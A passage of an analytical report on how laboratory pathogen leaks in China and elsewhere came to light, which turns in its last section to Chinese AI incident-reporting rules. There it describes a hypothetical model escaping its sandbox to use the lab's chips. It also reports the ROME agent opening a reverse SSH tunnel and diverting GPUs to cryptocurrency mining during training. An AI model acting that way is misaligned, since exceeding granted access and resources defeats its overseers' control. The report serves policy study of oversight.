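The panel concluded that the available evidence favours an animal origin, but that it could neither confirm nor exclude a laboratory accident without the missing records. When WHO released the assessment, its head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that all hypotheses "must remain on the table" (WHO, 2025). Some members objected, and three, from China, Russia and Cambodia, asked not to be listed as authors. In a later *Nature* commentary, reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center as *COVID's origins*, 23 of the original 27 members repeated that most peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin.

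American intelligence agencies have disagreed about the pandemic's origin. By WHO's summary, in 2023 the National Intelligence Council and four agencies favoured an infected animal as the source, the FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory incident, and the CIA and one other agency were undecided. The agencies had found no direct evidence of an accident, or of the virus in a Wuhan laboratory before the pandemic. The press has since reported on a newer CIA assessment, but the panel could not review it because it was not public.

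The Trump administration has taken a firmer position. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory as the true origin of COVID-19. In June 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) released nearly 400 pages of records. ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026) called research at the Wuhan institute "widely viewed as the source of the unintentional lab leak". The scientists on WHO's panel don't share that view, and it isn't clear that every American agency agreed to the wording.

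The most relevant document in the release may be a May 2020 assessment by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American government laboratory. It concluded that all the conditions necessary for an accidental release existed at the Wuhan institute, according to *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe*, an article by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know. The Washington Times (2026) lists the conditions, which include closely related viruses, genetic modification of bat coronaviruses and accidents with coronavirus materials. If the assessment is right, a leak was possible, but showing that one happened would take other evidence, such as an infected employee or a matching virus in a freezer.

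The US government has also withheld intelligence on COVID's origins. In November 2026 a retired CIA officer who had helped review it argued that the government could release more. The officer told Kamb (2026), in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*, that the reports were still readable after censors had removed the sensitive parts.

### A refusal is not a concealed leak

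The Wuhan laboratories don't belong in a table of disclosure delays, because nobody has established that they had a first release or a first illness to count from. Counting Wuhan as a concealed leak would also be circular, since it would mean assuming that China hid a leak there because it hides leaks, and then using Wuhan as evidence that it does.

The refusal to hand over records is weak evidence about the origin, because the government might well have refused in either case. Suppose it would refuse 95% of the time if there had been a leak and 80% of the time if there had not. A refusal would then multiply the odds of a leak by only about 1.2 (0.95/0.80). The true figures are unknown, but there are good reasons to think the second is high. American intelligence agencies wrote in 2021 that China's resistance partly reflected its own uncertainty about where an investigation might lead, and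 its frustration at political pressure. They also agreed that Chinese officials had not known of the virus before the outbreak. Officials who didn't know whether a laboratory had caused the pandemic would have had a motive to keep investigators out even if there had been no leak.

Refusing to share records also hurts the laboratories if they are innocent. One researcher whom some theories identify as an early patient tested negative in 2020, according to private communications cited in a scientific review that the panel summarised. Documented test results for the whole staff would be far more convincing.

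The refusal is much stronger as evidence about disclosure, because WHO's requests and China's answer are on record. In 2004, WHO's experts entered the Beijing virology institute about a week after the authorities closed it. After 2020, WHO repeatedly asked for records from two Wuhan laboratories and didn't get them. At the time of the 2004 visit, the outbreak was small and the health ministry already suspected its own institute. In the later case, millions had died, foreign politicians were demanding that China pay, and an admission could have done China enormous harm. The comparison suggests that Chinese authorities can open a laboratory to outsiders when they consider the damage manageable, but that earlier openness is a poor guide to what they will do when the potential damage is very large. Two cases can't establish this as a rule, but it is a reasonable expectation.

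### Three new laws

The pandemic also led China to rewrite much of its law on outbreaks. Yang traces the changes.

| Law | Passed | In force | Main addition for a laboratory leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity Law | October 2020 | April 2021 | Covers laboratory safety and epidemics in one national law |
| Revised infectious-disease law | April 2025 | September 2025 | Allows the strictest controls before anyone knows the cause |
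| Public Health Emergency Response Law | September 2025 | November 2025 | Clearer duties to report, with protection for people who do |

Legislators first considered the Biosecurity Law in October 2019, before the pandemic. It calls for better surveillance, early warning, reporting and tracing, and it makes biosecurity part of national security. That status gives ministries more reason to act on a leak, which could help disclosure, but it may also give them more reason to treat the details as secret.

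Revising the infectious-disease law took far longer. The health ministry published a draft in October 2020, but the legislature did not pass the law until April 2025. Yang thinks this was mainly because China's Covid policy kept changing during the drafting, and because the leadership had little interest in examining early mistakes while it was celebrating its success against the virus.

Yang writes that both 2025 laws "prohibit concealment, delay, and interference in reporting". The emergency law sets the two-hour deadline for hospitals. The laws also respond to events in Wuhan, where the authorities investigated or punished doctors who had circulated warnings. The 2020 draft protected "lawful reporters" from liability, and the emergency law includes what Yang calls a reporting immunity mechanism.

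This protection probably most helps a doctor or technician whose alarm turns out to be false. It is less certain to help someone who tells a journalist or posts a warning online, because "lawful" suggests going through official channels. Yang also doesn't describe any leniency for an institute that reports its own leak, so this gap in the 2004 regulation may remain.

Higher-level authorities no longer have a monopoly on publishing regular figures, but publication is still a matter for the authorities. The new duties Yang describes are mainly to report to officials, and he mentions none that would make a company tell its neighbours about a leak. In Harbin and Lanzhou, officials knew far more than they published, and faster reporting to them would not have solved that.

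### Hotlines, rewards and online drug sales

The rules issued since the laws may prove more useful than the laws. In November 2025 the disease-control administration told provinces to set up or improve ways for the public to report signs of an outbreak, including hotlines, websites and WeChat accounts. In December it and the health ministry ordered hospitals to monitor diseases of unknown cause and the number of visits to fever clinics, and to report anything abnormal. The same surveillance system is supposed to draw on public opinion and online medicine sales. Since February 2026 there have also been rewards for the first people to report a major outbreak.

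Such a system might have caught the Lanzhou leak earlier, because residents were ill about two months before anyone tested the institute's students. A cluster of fevers and aching joints in one neighbourhood could have led to blood tests. But many of the infected people had no symptoms, and a few dozen mild fevers might still have been mistaken for ordinary colds. In Beijing in 2004, the system might have flagged Song's unexplained pneumonia, but only if somebody had thought it abnormal.

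It would not have helped in Chongqing, where nobody was ill and so there were no fevers or medicine sales to count. The warning came from antibody results in the company's own health checks. A rule requiring whoever runs such checks to send every positive *Brucella* result to the local CDC would have cost little and brought in investigators years earlier.

A technical system also depends on the officials who run it. The national disease-control administration, created in 2021, gives local CDCs professional direction from Beijing, and by September 2024 it had counterparts at every level of government. But Yang argues that local authorities still have considerable discretion and that officials have career reasons to contain bad news. He expects China to handle the next major outbreak better than it handled Wuhan, though he thinks the first uncertain days will be the hardest test. That seems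 right for a large outbreak but may be too optimistic for a small leak, which a city has a better chance of keeping secret.

The leaks in Beijing, Harbin, Lanzhou and Chongqing all came to light before any of the three laws took effect, and the catalogue of leaks by Dhawan and colleagues stops in 2024, so neither can show how the 2025 laws work in practice. Formal preparations have given people false confidence before. In spring 2019 Gao Fu, then head of China CDC, said he was "very confident" that nothing like SARS would happen again, citing the country's surveillance system.

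## What brought the leaks to light, and how other countries compare

Four Chinese leaks are documented well enough to compare: Beijing in 2004, Harbin in 2010–11, Lanzhou in 2019 and Chongqing in 2020. Wuhan is excluded because nobody has established that a leak happened there. For each leak, the table gives the first inside signal, which only the responsible organisation could see, and the first outside signal, which it could not control. In three of the cities, patients saw doctors for weeks before anyone recognised the disease, so the table dates outside signals from the first positive test.

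| Leak and day 0 | First inside signal | First outside signal | Event public | Source public | Scale public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing: 8 February 2004, first illnesses | Two feverish researchers, day 0 | Nurse's test, day 73 | Day 74 | Day 75 (suspected), day 144 (confirmed) | Day 103 |
| Harbin: 19 December 2010, goat class | Sick students, days 13 to 43 | Hospital test, day 85 | Day 258 | Day 258 | Day 258 |
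| Lanzhou: 24 July 2019, first release | None known at the plant | Tests at the institute next door, day 127 | Day 135 | Day 155 | Day 419 |
| Chongqing: 16 December 2020, report to the city's CDC | Staff tests, from 2015 | None | Day 679 | Company never named | Day 679 |

In the Lanzhou case, 6 December was 135 days after 24 July. The authorities named the plant 20 days later, on day 155, and published the first count in the thousands 264 days after that, on day 419. In the Beijing case, *Caijing* reported the two February infections on 21 May 2004, 103 days after 8 February. The report to WHO came on 22 April, 28 days after Song's first fever on 25 March.

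Some of these delays depend on which dates are used. China Services Info's *Better biosafety oversight planned after outbreak* dates the first report of the Lanzhou outbreak to 2 December, but doesn't specify whether it went to officials or the public. If it went to the public, the delay was 131 days rather than 135. Harbin's delay rises from 258 days to 303 if the count starts on 4 November, when the university's period of risk began. Chongqing's 679 days is the most lenient count, because the company had been collecting positive tests for years. The public waited nearly seven years if the count starts at the end of 2015.

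### Who raised the alarm

The dates suggest the hypothesis that leaks became public when evidence appeared somewhere the responsible organisation didn't control, and that internal signals alone led to no announcement. The Beijing leak fits this best. After two researchers at the institute fell ill, 73 days passed with no public announcement. Then a hospital unconnected to the institute reported the nurse's positive test, and the public knew the next day.

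The Lanzhou leak came to light partly by luck, because the plant's neighbour, which raised the alarm, was a veterinary research institute. A researcher there noticed *Brucella* in laboratory mice, and colleagues knew which blood test to ask for. Genetic evidence has since strengthened the case against the plant. According to Vives-Soto and colleagues, tests on patients' samples identified A19, one of the plant's two vaccine strains.

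The first confirmation from outside Gansu came from Heilongjiang, where some of the institute's students were studying. Sixth Tone reported that the veterinary institute in Harbin organised health checks for its students after hearing about the infections in Lanzhou. A hospital diagnosed six of them and entered the cases in the national online reporting system. The provincial CDC saw the cases there at 5 p.m. on 7 December, according to *Heilongjiang Health Commission notified some students of Brucella antibody* (2019), a repost of the official notice. The province publicly confirmed the infections two days later, the same day the news site *The Paper* reported them.

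The reporting network built after SARS worked quickly here, helped by two circumstances. The hospital appears to be the one that treated the goat-class patients in 2011, so its doctors were unusually likely to recognise brucellosis. Disclosure was also an easy decision for Heilongjiang, because its health commission could call the disease "imported brucellosis" and any blame would fall on another province.

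### Where the pattern breaks down

Harbin is the clearest exception. A hospital outside the university got a positive test result on 14 March 2011, but the public heard nothing for another 173 days. According to Cang and Zhou's dates, that hospital treated the patients until 29 August, so the news came out only after most of the treatment was over. An outside signal can evidently stay hidden from the public if it reaches only doctors, patients and officials.

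The Lanzhou veterinary institute is an exception in the other direction. For the institute, the positive tests were inside evidence, yet it announced them within eight days. Online rumours may have left it little choice, but staff gossip is a common way for inside evidence to get out, and here the news got out that way within a week.

Chongqing doesn't fully fit the pattern either. No outside signal ever appeared, but the event and its scale became public because disease-control staff wrote a journal article.

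The hypothesis also explains little about scale. By the end of February 2020, more than 3,000 people in Lanzhou had tested positive. Some of them knew their own results, and the hospitals knew their patients' results, but only the city could count the total. On 3 January, Caixin had already reported that more than ten people had tested positive among those who received results from the first three days of public testing. That was strong evidence that the leak had reached the neighbourhood, but the official count stayed at 203 for another 256 days after the report.

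These exceptions still allow a weaker claim, that outside signals usually forced the authorities to admit that people were infected, and often to name the source soon afterwards, but did much less to get the number of people affected published. Four cases can't prove even this, particularly since the claim comes from those same cases. The foreign cases are a slightly better test.

### What the journalists added

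Journalists influenced when officials disclosed these infections but didn't discover any of them. *China Youth Daily* and Caixin published what officials already knew, and *Caijing* reported two cases that investigators had found by testing the institute's staff. Harbin's university held its press conference two days after *China Youth Daily*'s report, and Lanzhou released its count one day after Caixin's. The health ministry took 41 days to follow *Caijing*.

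They also supplied many of the details, such as the refrigerator in the corridor at the Beijing institute. Parts of that record could easily be lost. When Demaneuf reviewed the case in 2020, the *People's Daily* article on the ministry's findings seemed to have disappeared from the newspaper's website, although screenshots survived on blogs.

All this reporting depended on people who had a reason to talk. The Harbin students wanted compensation, and Lanzhou's residents wanted a diagnosis. In Chongqing nobody was ill, and there seems to have been no press investigation.

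### Could Caixin do it again?

Chinese reporters could probably still expose such a leak, though the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is thin. The magazine Caixin still publishes critical reporting. The Italian weekly Internazionale has a page of articles translated from Caixin, including one from April 2026 about hospitals selling patients' data and one from July about harsh methods at centres that discipline troubled teenagers. Both subjects embarrass powerful institutions, but neither is as dangerous for officials as a city withholding thousands of test results.

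Other signs are worse. *Keeping China's Labor Misery Off the Record* (Haime, 2026) describes a wave of labour arrests and the closure of outlets and social media accounts that covered the subject. In *没人问问，是怎么走到今天这一步的？* (2026), an essay carried by China Digital Times, a blogger complained that an investigation can take months of undercover work and cost several hundred thousand yuan, only for censors to delete it within three minutes. The blogger's figures are not measurements, but an editor who believes them will commission fewer investigations.

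Radio Free Asia's *“保护卫士”报告披露CGTN内部新闻审查* (2026) adds eight former employees' accounts of how CGTN, the state's international broadcaster, chooses and censors stories. These accounts matter less here, since nobody expected CGTN to expose a leak.

Deleting an article may also come too late to help the officials concerned. In Lanzhou, the company's share price had fallen and the city had published its count by the evening after Caixin's article appeared. The article might have had much the same effect even if it had stayed online for only one working day. The greater danger is that nobody writes such an article, especially when there are few victims or the subject matters to the national government as well as to one city.

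### Singapore and Taiwan, 2003

Two other Asian laboratories leaked SARS in the year before the Beijing outbreak, which makes them the closest comparison available.

In Singapore, a doctoral student visited a BSL-3 laboratory on 23 August 2003 to prepare samples of West Nile virus. According to Demaneuf, the student had received 20 minutes of training. The laboratory also worked on SARS, and his samples turned out to contain both viruses. He fell ill on 26 August and went to a general practitioner, a hospital emergency department and a Chinese physician before the hospital admitted him on 3 September. Like Song in Beijing, he did not know he had handled SARS.

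The health ministry set up a panel of 11 local and foreign experts. The patient's virus was nearly identical to the one strain the laboratory used, according to *Review Panel Concludes that Laboratory was Source of SARS-CoV Infection*, a notice from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Newspapers were reporting that the laboratory was the source by 24 September, 29 days after the patient fell ill.

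Beijing was just as fast by one measure, since the first public mention of a laboratory source also came 29 days after Song's first fever. But Singapore went on to publish the panel's full report, including the missing freezer, the filter problems and records so poor that nobody could establish whether live SARS virus was in the laboratory on the day of the visit. The panel then inspected other laboratories and found faults there too, and the environment minister apologised. China's ministry confirmed the source 98 days after Song's fever, and only extracts of its analysis became public.

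Singapore disclosed its leak without an aggressive press. Demaneuf notes that the local media were strongly controlled and don't seem to have added anything to the official account. But Singapore's case was easier, because the only patient recovered and infected nobody.

Taiwan's leak happened in a military laboratory, where a lieutenant colonel named Chan found a leaking bag of waste in a sealed cabinet on 6 December 2003. He was in a hurry to get to a conference in Singapore, so he put his head inside and wiped up the spill with alcohol, without proper protection. He felt unwell on 8 December and had a fever two days later.

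Chan suspected SARS and hid at home. His father told a television station that Chan wanted to die there because he feared the illness would shame his laboratory and his country. He went to hospital on 16 December only after his father threatened suicide. Chan had told a clinic at his own institution that he had influenza, and nobody there checked on him during his six days of absence. The laboratory had no record that he was at work on the day of the spill, because he was using a borrowed access card.

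The case became public within about a day of his diagnosis in hospital, eight or nine days after his first symptoms. Taiwan therefore supports the modest version of the hypothesis, since nothing came of the signals inside the lab until a hospital diagnosis led to an announcement. Taiwan is also a democracy with a lively press, which suggests that the failure to act on inside signals owes more to shame and hierarchy than to one political system.

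### Anthrax, polio vaccine and foot-and-mouth disease

The older and larger cases come mainly from Dhawan and colleagues.

Workers at the Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk had complained about clogged filters and neglected maintenance. In early April 1979, somebody removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and didn't replace it, and the machines ran for several hours without it. Anthrax reached a ceramics factory and the town nearby. The official Soviet count was eventually 96 cases and 66 deaths, while witnesses spoke of about 105 deaths.

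Senior officers at the plant learned of the accident, but nobody informed the city or the defence ministry in Moscow. Outside signals were strong, since hospitals were filling with dying patients. That November, a Russian magazine reported an explosion and a cloud of bacteria, and Western agencies picked up the report. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, falsified records of the early cases and refused to let in independent scientists. The KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. A government willing to do that can hide the source for years even when hospitals are full of victims, which is an important limit on the hypothesis.

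The United States provides one example of prompt disclosure and one of very bad disclosure. In April 1955 Cutter Laboratories, a Californian company, sold polio vaccine that contained some live virus. About 400,000 people received it within ten days. Paralysis typically began in the injected arm, and Idaho had 88 polio cases between April and June, when it usually had about 11. This evidence made the connection to the vaccine hard for doctors to miss. Cutter's vaccine was off the market by 27 April, less than four weeks after the earliest possible injection. The vaccine severely paralysed 164 people and killed ten.

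A second company, Wyeth, was responsible for 37 polio cases from the same type of vaccine. The report on those cases was kept from the public and, according to Dhawan and colleagues, even from public health authorities. They don't say who decided this. Their sources for this include a 2007 history of the Cutter affair, so the story was public by then at the latest. The Wyeth failure was probably easier to keep quiet because it involved fewer patients. The Lanzhou leak might also have been easier to keep quiet if it had infected fewer people.

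Britain's leak came to light when cattle fell sick. Genetic analysis dates the escape of foot-and-mouth virus from the Pirbright site to between 13 and 26 July 2007, and the government reported the outbreak on 3 August. By 7 September, *The Guardian* was reporting that official inquiries blamed the site's drains. There too, people at the site had long known about the damaged pipes but had not repaired them. The two organisations there blamed each other, and it is still uncertain which released the virus.

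Even then, the authorities underestimated the outbreak. They declared it over too early and relaxed their checks, and a second cluster appeared in mid-September. They had failed to detect an infected farm linking the two clusters, which is different from withholding a count.

| Foreign leak | Counted from | Event public | Source public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, 2003 | First illness | Within 29 days | Within 29 days |
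| Taiwan, 2003 | First illness | 8 or 9 days | 8 or 9 days |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Release on 3 or 4 April | About 435 days | 13 years |
| Cutter, 1955 | First injections | Under 4 weeks | Under 4 weeks |
| Wyeth, 1955 | First injections | Date unknown | By 2007 |
| Pirbright, 2007 | Release | 8 to 21 days | At most 43 to 56 days |

The Sverdlovsk figure of 435 days runs to 12 June 1980, when residents officially heard about the meat.

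### How much of this is Chinese

Not much of the early silence is unique to China. Employees hid symptoms in Taiwan, managers neglected drains in England, and officers at Sverdlovsk didn't tell the city or Moscow. Failing to check that a pathogen is dead isn't unique to China either. Before Cutter's vaccine went on sale, Swedish researchers had presented evidence that the method for killing the virus didn't work, but the vaccine's inventor, Jonas Salk, didn't make the changes they proposed.

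Lanzhou's long delay in publishing the count is less common. Nobody involved in the four quick foreign disclosures is known to have held thousands of positive test results for half a year without publishing them. The closest parallels are Wyeth and the secret weapons plant at Sverdlovsk. China also published less afterwards. Singapore released its panel's report, and the British parliament received a review of the Pirbright outbreak in 2008, but neither Beijing nor Lanzhou produced a comparably full public account.

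Incentives may explain some of the difference. Dhawan and colleagues note that governments must notify the international animal-health body of a disease like foot-and-mouth within 24 hours of confirming it, and that delay can bring immediate trade bans. They find no tangible penalties in the equivalent rules for human disease. Britain's speed in 2007 may therefore reflect concern for livestock exports as well as candour, and the country might have been slower to disclose a disease that affected only laboratory staff.

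Dhawan and colleagues conclude that delay is a recurring feature of laboratory leaks everywhere. They listed 70 incidents, studied seven groups of them closely and found seven common themes, including misinformation and slow government action and communication. Delay wasn't universal even among the seven groups. They praise Colombia for timely surveillance during a 1995 epidemic of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a mosquito-borne disease of horses and people. That epidemic may have started with a laboratory strain.

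Their review catalogues the seven cases well, but it is a weak test because they chose cases that other people had already studied in detail and didn't compare them with a matching set of natural outbreaks. Governments also respond slowly to natural outbreaks, as China did with SARS in 2003, so delay can't show that a disease came from a laboratory. The reviewers accept that their criteria are meant to generate hypotheses and can't establish an origin. The details also need checking, since they say 747 people were quarantined at the Beijing institute, whereas Liang and colleagues give that figure for contacts across the whole city.

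### The leaks missing from every list

Every delay quoted so far comes from a leak that somebody eventually disclosed. Leaks that remain hidden are not counted, so these delays understate how long leaks stay hidden.

Suppose ten leaks occur and six become public, after 10, 20, 30, 60, 100 and 400 days. The median delay for those six is 45 days. If the other four are still secret after more than 400 days, the median for all ten is 250 days, halfway between the fifth and sixth values (100 and 400). The public cases alone would therefore understate the median delay by a factor of more than five.

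The bias can also make the typical delay look too long, because journals and newspapers may never cover a minor, harmless infection that a laboratory reports the same day. For serious leaks, though, the hidden cases are the larger worry.

Studies of vaccine plants give some idea of how many infections may go unrecorded. Vives-Soto and colleagues searched the medical literature and found only three studies that tested workers at *Brucella* vaccine plants for infection, in Argentina, Spain and Chongqing. Each found infection in at least 40% of the people tested. Researchers may have picked plants with a known problem, but it would be surprising if other plants had no infections. Most of the infected workers in Spain and Chongqing were not ill, so without a blood test they would never have appeared in any record.

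In May 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus appeared in north-eastern China and soon afterwards in the Soviet Union. It was closely related to strains from 1949 and 1950, so it had probably been kept in a freezer since then. Chinese and Soviet virologists rejected the idea of a laboratory accident. Western scientists avoided the subject to protect cooperation during the Cold War, and according to Dhawan and colleagues, the laboratory explanation became widely accepted only in 2009–10. Nobody has identified the laboratory. Scientists could tell that the virus was unusual because it was more than 25 years out of date. If a strain that was already circulating had escaped, it would have looked like ordinary flu.

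The same problem limits any test of inside and outside signals. Undisclosed leaks that produced only inside signals would be the best evidence for the hypothesis, but those leaks can't be counted. The problem also makes comparisons between countries unreliable, because a country with more blood tests and freer newspapers will have more known leaks and may therefore look worse.

Recent years look better than they should for a similar reason. Only six years have passed since December 2020, so any known leak from that month must have come to light within six years. If the source of a leak that month took as long to come out as Sverdlovsk's did, the public would learn the source in 2033.

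## What Chinese AI labs must report, and what they have disclosed

No Chinese rule in force in December 2026 appears to require a company to report that an AI model misbehaved during training. The closest requirement is a duty to report cybersecurity incidents, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, detailed in measures that took effect on 1 November 2025. The measures cover hacked databases and crashed networks, and whether they also cover an AI failure depends mostly on how much damage it does.

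### Damage decides what counts

Huanqiu's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025), a transcript of the regulator's answers to journalists, gives the CAC's definition of an incident. The event must harm a network, an information system or the data in it, and must have a negative effect on the state, society or the economy. The cause can be human error, an attack, a software fault or something else, so the definition doesn't exclude an action by a model.

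Companies have to report only incidents that reach the "relatively large" level. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives the example of a leak of personal information about more than a million citizens. Direct losses of more than 5 million yuan, about $700,000, also qualify.

Above that level, operators of critical infrastructure must report within one hour and other companies within four (ABI Research, 2025, *November Deadline Approaches for Chinese Network Operators' New Cyber Incident Responsibilities*). An ordinary company reports to the CAC's office in its province. The deadline runs from when the company detects the incident, so it can't wait to report a serious incident until it has worked out whether a hacker or its own model was responsible. This is an improvement on the 2004 biosafety regulation, where the time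 limit starts only after staff confirm that an infection came from work.

Unlike the biosafety regulation, the measures allow lighter punishment, or none, for a company that took reasonable precautions, limited the damage and reported on time. They don't require anyone to tell the public either, though a separate law on personal information generally requires a company to tell people whose data has leaked. Incidents involving state secrets follow other rules, according to a translation by CBL Translations. A failure in a secret government project might therefore never reach the ordinary reporting system.

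DLA Piper (2025) describes the incident reporting measures that took effect in November 2025 as further guidance on existing laws, and Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) finds no new substantive obligations in them. That seems right about the duty to report, which already existed, but a threshold and a deadline make a general duty much easier to enforce.

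### The law and the voluntary guides

China's legislature passed an amended Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, according to *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide from Japan's trade-promotion agency, JETRO. The law, which took effect in January 2026, keeps the general duty to report incidents and raises the maximum fine to 10 million yuan. A new article on AI calls for better risk monitoring and safety supervision but doesn't define an AI incident.

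The other documents come mainly from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, discusses the danger of people losing control of AI and recommends sharing information about risks and preparing for emergencies. Of these documents, it comes closest to addressing internal failures, but it is voluntary and sets no reporting deadline.

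A week later, TC260 issued an emergency-response guide for companies that offer generative AI services. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that the guide sorts incidents into ten categories, including harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks, and ranks their severity by factors such as the service's importance and the size of business losses. Lexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) adds that the guide covers management and technical responses.

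Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) notes that the guide also covers misinformation and attacks on AI services. The headline mentions only content control, but it fairly reflects the guide's emphasis. The guide easily covers a chatbot that gives millions of users a forbidden answer, but an unreleased model isn't yet a service.

In January 2026, TC260 was drafting another guide, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), on the safe application of AI. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Ant Group were among the organisations that helped to write it, so large developers have a say in how such guidance describes an incident. It too is a practice guide, so companies do not have to follow it.

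| Document | Binding? | What triggers a report | Deadline | Must the public be told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident-reporting measures, November 2025 | Yes | Damage at the "relatively large" level or above | 1 or 4 hours | No |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law, January 2026 | Yes | An event that endangers network security | Left to the measures | No general duty |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | No | No fixed trigger | None | No |
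| Emergency guide for generative AI services, September 2025 | No | An incident in one of ten categories | None that binds | No binding duty |

### A harmless escape that nobody has to report

Suppose that at 2 a.m. a model in training breaks out of its sandbox, the isolated environment where it runs programs. It connects to a server outside the company and uses 40 of the lab's chips for a task nobody assigned. Engineers notice at 8 a.m. and cut the connection. No data has leaked, and no customer has noticed.

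The company would first have to decide whether this was an incident. The model misused an information system, so the first part of the definition may apply. A negative effect on the state, society or the economy is harder to find.

The loss would also fall far below the reporting threshold of 5 million yuan. Forty chips for six hours is 240 chip-hours, which at an assumed price of 20 yuan an hour comes to 4,800 yuan, about a thousandth of the threshold. The company could therefore fix the sandbox and continue training without telling anyone. If the same model had leaked the personal records of 1.2 million customers, the company would have had four hours to report it.

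Biosafety law is much stricter, requiring a laboratory to report even a single infected researcher. Reporting under the cybersecurity rules depends only on damage already done, so an AI lab would not have to report the equivalent of the February 2004 infections in Beijing.

Models in training constantly take unwanted actions, most of them trivial, and a damage threshold keeps officials from being overwhelmed by reports of them. But a rule could require labs to report a few serious kinds of behaviour, such as opening an unauthorised connection to the internet, whether or not they caused a loss.

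### What companies have promised

Chinese developers have also signed voluntary commitments. Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, alongside OpenAI, Google and others. Signatories promised to assess severe risks, set limits they would not exceed and explain publicly how they did so. They also agreed to work towards sharing information and to encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

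In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China. They promised to have safety teams, run tests designed to make models misbehave, and be more open about their safety practices.

Neither set gives companies a deadline for disclosing an incident. A signatory could describe its testing procedures in detail without mentioning that a model had escaped from a test. The Seoul text also lets companies withhold details that are commercially sensitive or would increase risk. Any disclosure by a Chinese lab of a harmless internal failure has therefore been close to voluntary.

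### ROME, an agent that mined cryptocurrency

The clearest public case comes from researchers affiliated with Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing company. They built ROME, an agent (a model that can run code and use other software to complete a task). *Let It Flow*, their December 2025 technical report, describes unauthorised behaviour during training.

The team trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic probed the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a badly configured network or an intruder.

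The violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The researchers compared the firewall's alert times with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. They found in the logs that the agent had started the actions itself. In one episode it had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an outgoing connection that can let someone outside send commands back in even when a firewall blocks incoming traffic. It had also diverted some of the team's graphics chips to cryptocurrency mining, and its tasks required neither the tunnel nor the mining.

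The matching times and the logs are good evidence that the agent did this, but the reason is less certain. *Let It Flow* treats the behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning and notes that no prompt had asked for tunnels or mining. But the training tasks drew on more than 20,000 public code repositories, and a malicious file in one of them might have triggered it. The account of the incident includes none of the logs, so outsiders can't check it.

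The account also gives no date, so nobody can work out the exact disclosure delay. ROME was based on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which came out in late April 2025, so the delay was probably no more than about eight months. The account identifies the source of the event but doesn't give the number of episodes, the amount of computing power lost or the owner of the server at the other end of the tunnel.

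The firewall alert came from within the lab's own corporate group, which includes Alibaba Cloud. But the security system that raised it was built to protect the cloud business, and the training curves had given no earlier warning. A smaller lab training its model on its own machines, with weaker security, might have noticed only that its chips were a little slow. A lab renting machines from another company might have heard about the problem from that company, so an outsider would have known about it too.

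The researchers had a reason to publish the incident, because it explained why they later built a collection of safety training data, with traps hidden in ordinary programming tasks and examples of how to avoid them. They described it in a few paragraphs of the chapter on training data, where few non-specialists would look. This disclosure resembles Chongqing's, which came through a scientific journal, except that here readers could tell which organisation was involved.

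It is unknown whether the team also told the authorities. The incident may have happened before the reporting measures took effect, and it probably fell below their threshold anyway.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi

When the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI launched the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it volunteered that it had removed cyberattack-related material from the training data and from the practice environments used in reinforcement learning, while keeping the model's general programming skills. The company aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

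Moonshot says it cut the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it measured the effect with an in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
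| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival | 85.7% |

The cuts removed about a tenth of the model's successes, and it still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with far more training in the later stages, which probably accounts for much of the increase. A model that becomes very good at programming also becomes better at finding security holes in programs, so filtering out explicit hacking material has a limited effect.

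*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) calls this part of the launch post frank and unusual, which is fair. No one could have learned by downloading the released model that Moonshot had a more dangerous version, or how much more dangerous it was. A company interested only in looking safe could have announced the filtering and left out the 81%.

Moonshot was describing a risk it had anticipated and reduced, though, not reporting an incident. Such a disclosure reflects well on the company, unlike an account of something going wrong. Moonshot also had reasons to appear careful. The White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips, an earlier model had embarrassed it in August, and China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools a week before the launch.

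### GLM-5.3, before and after release

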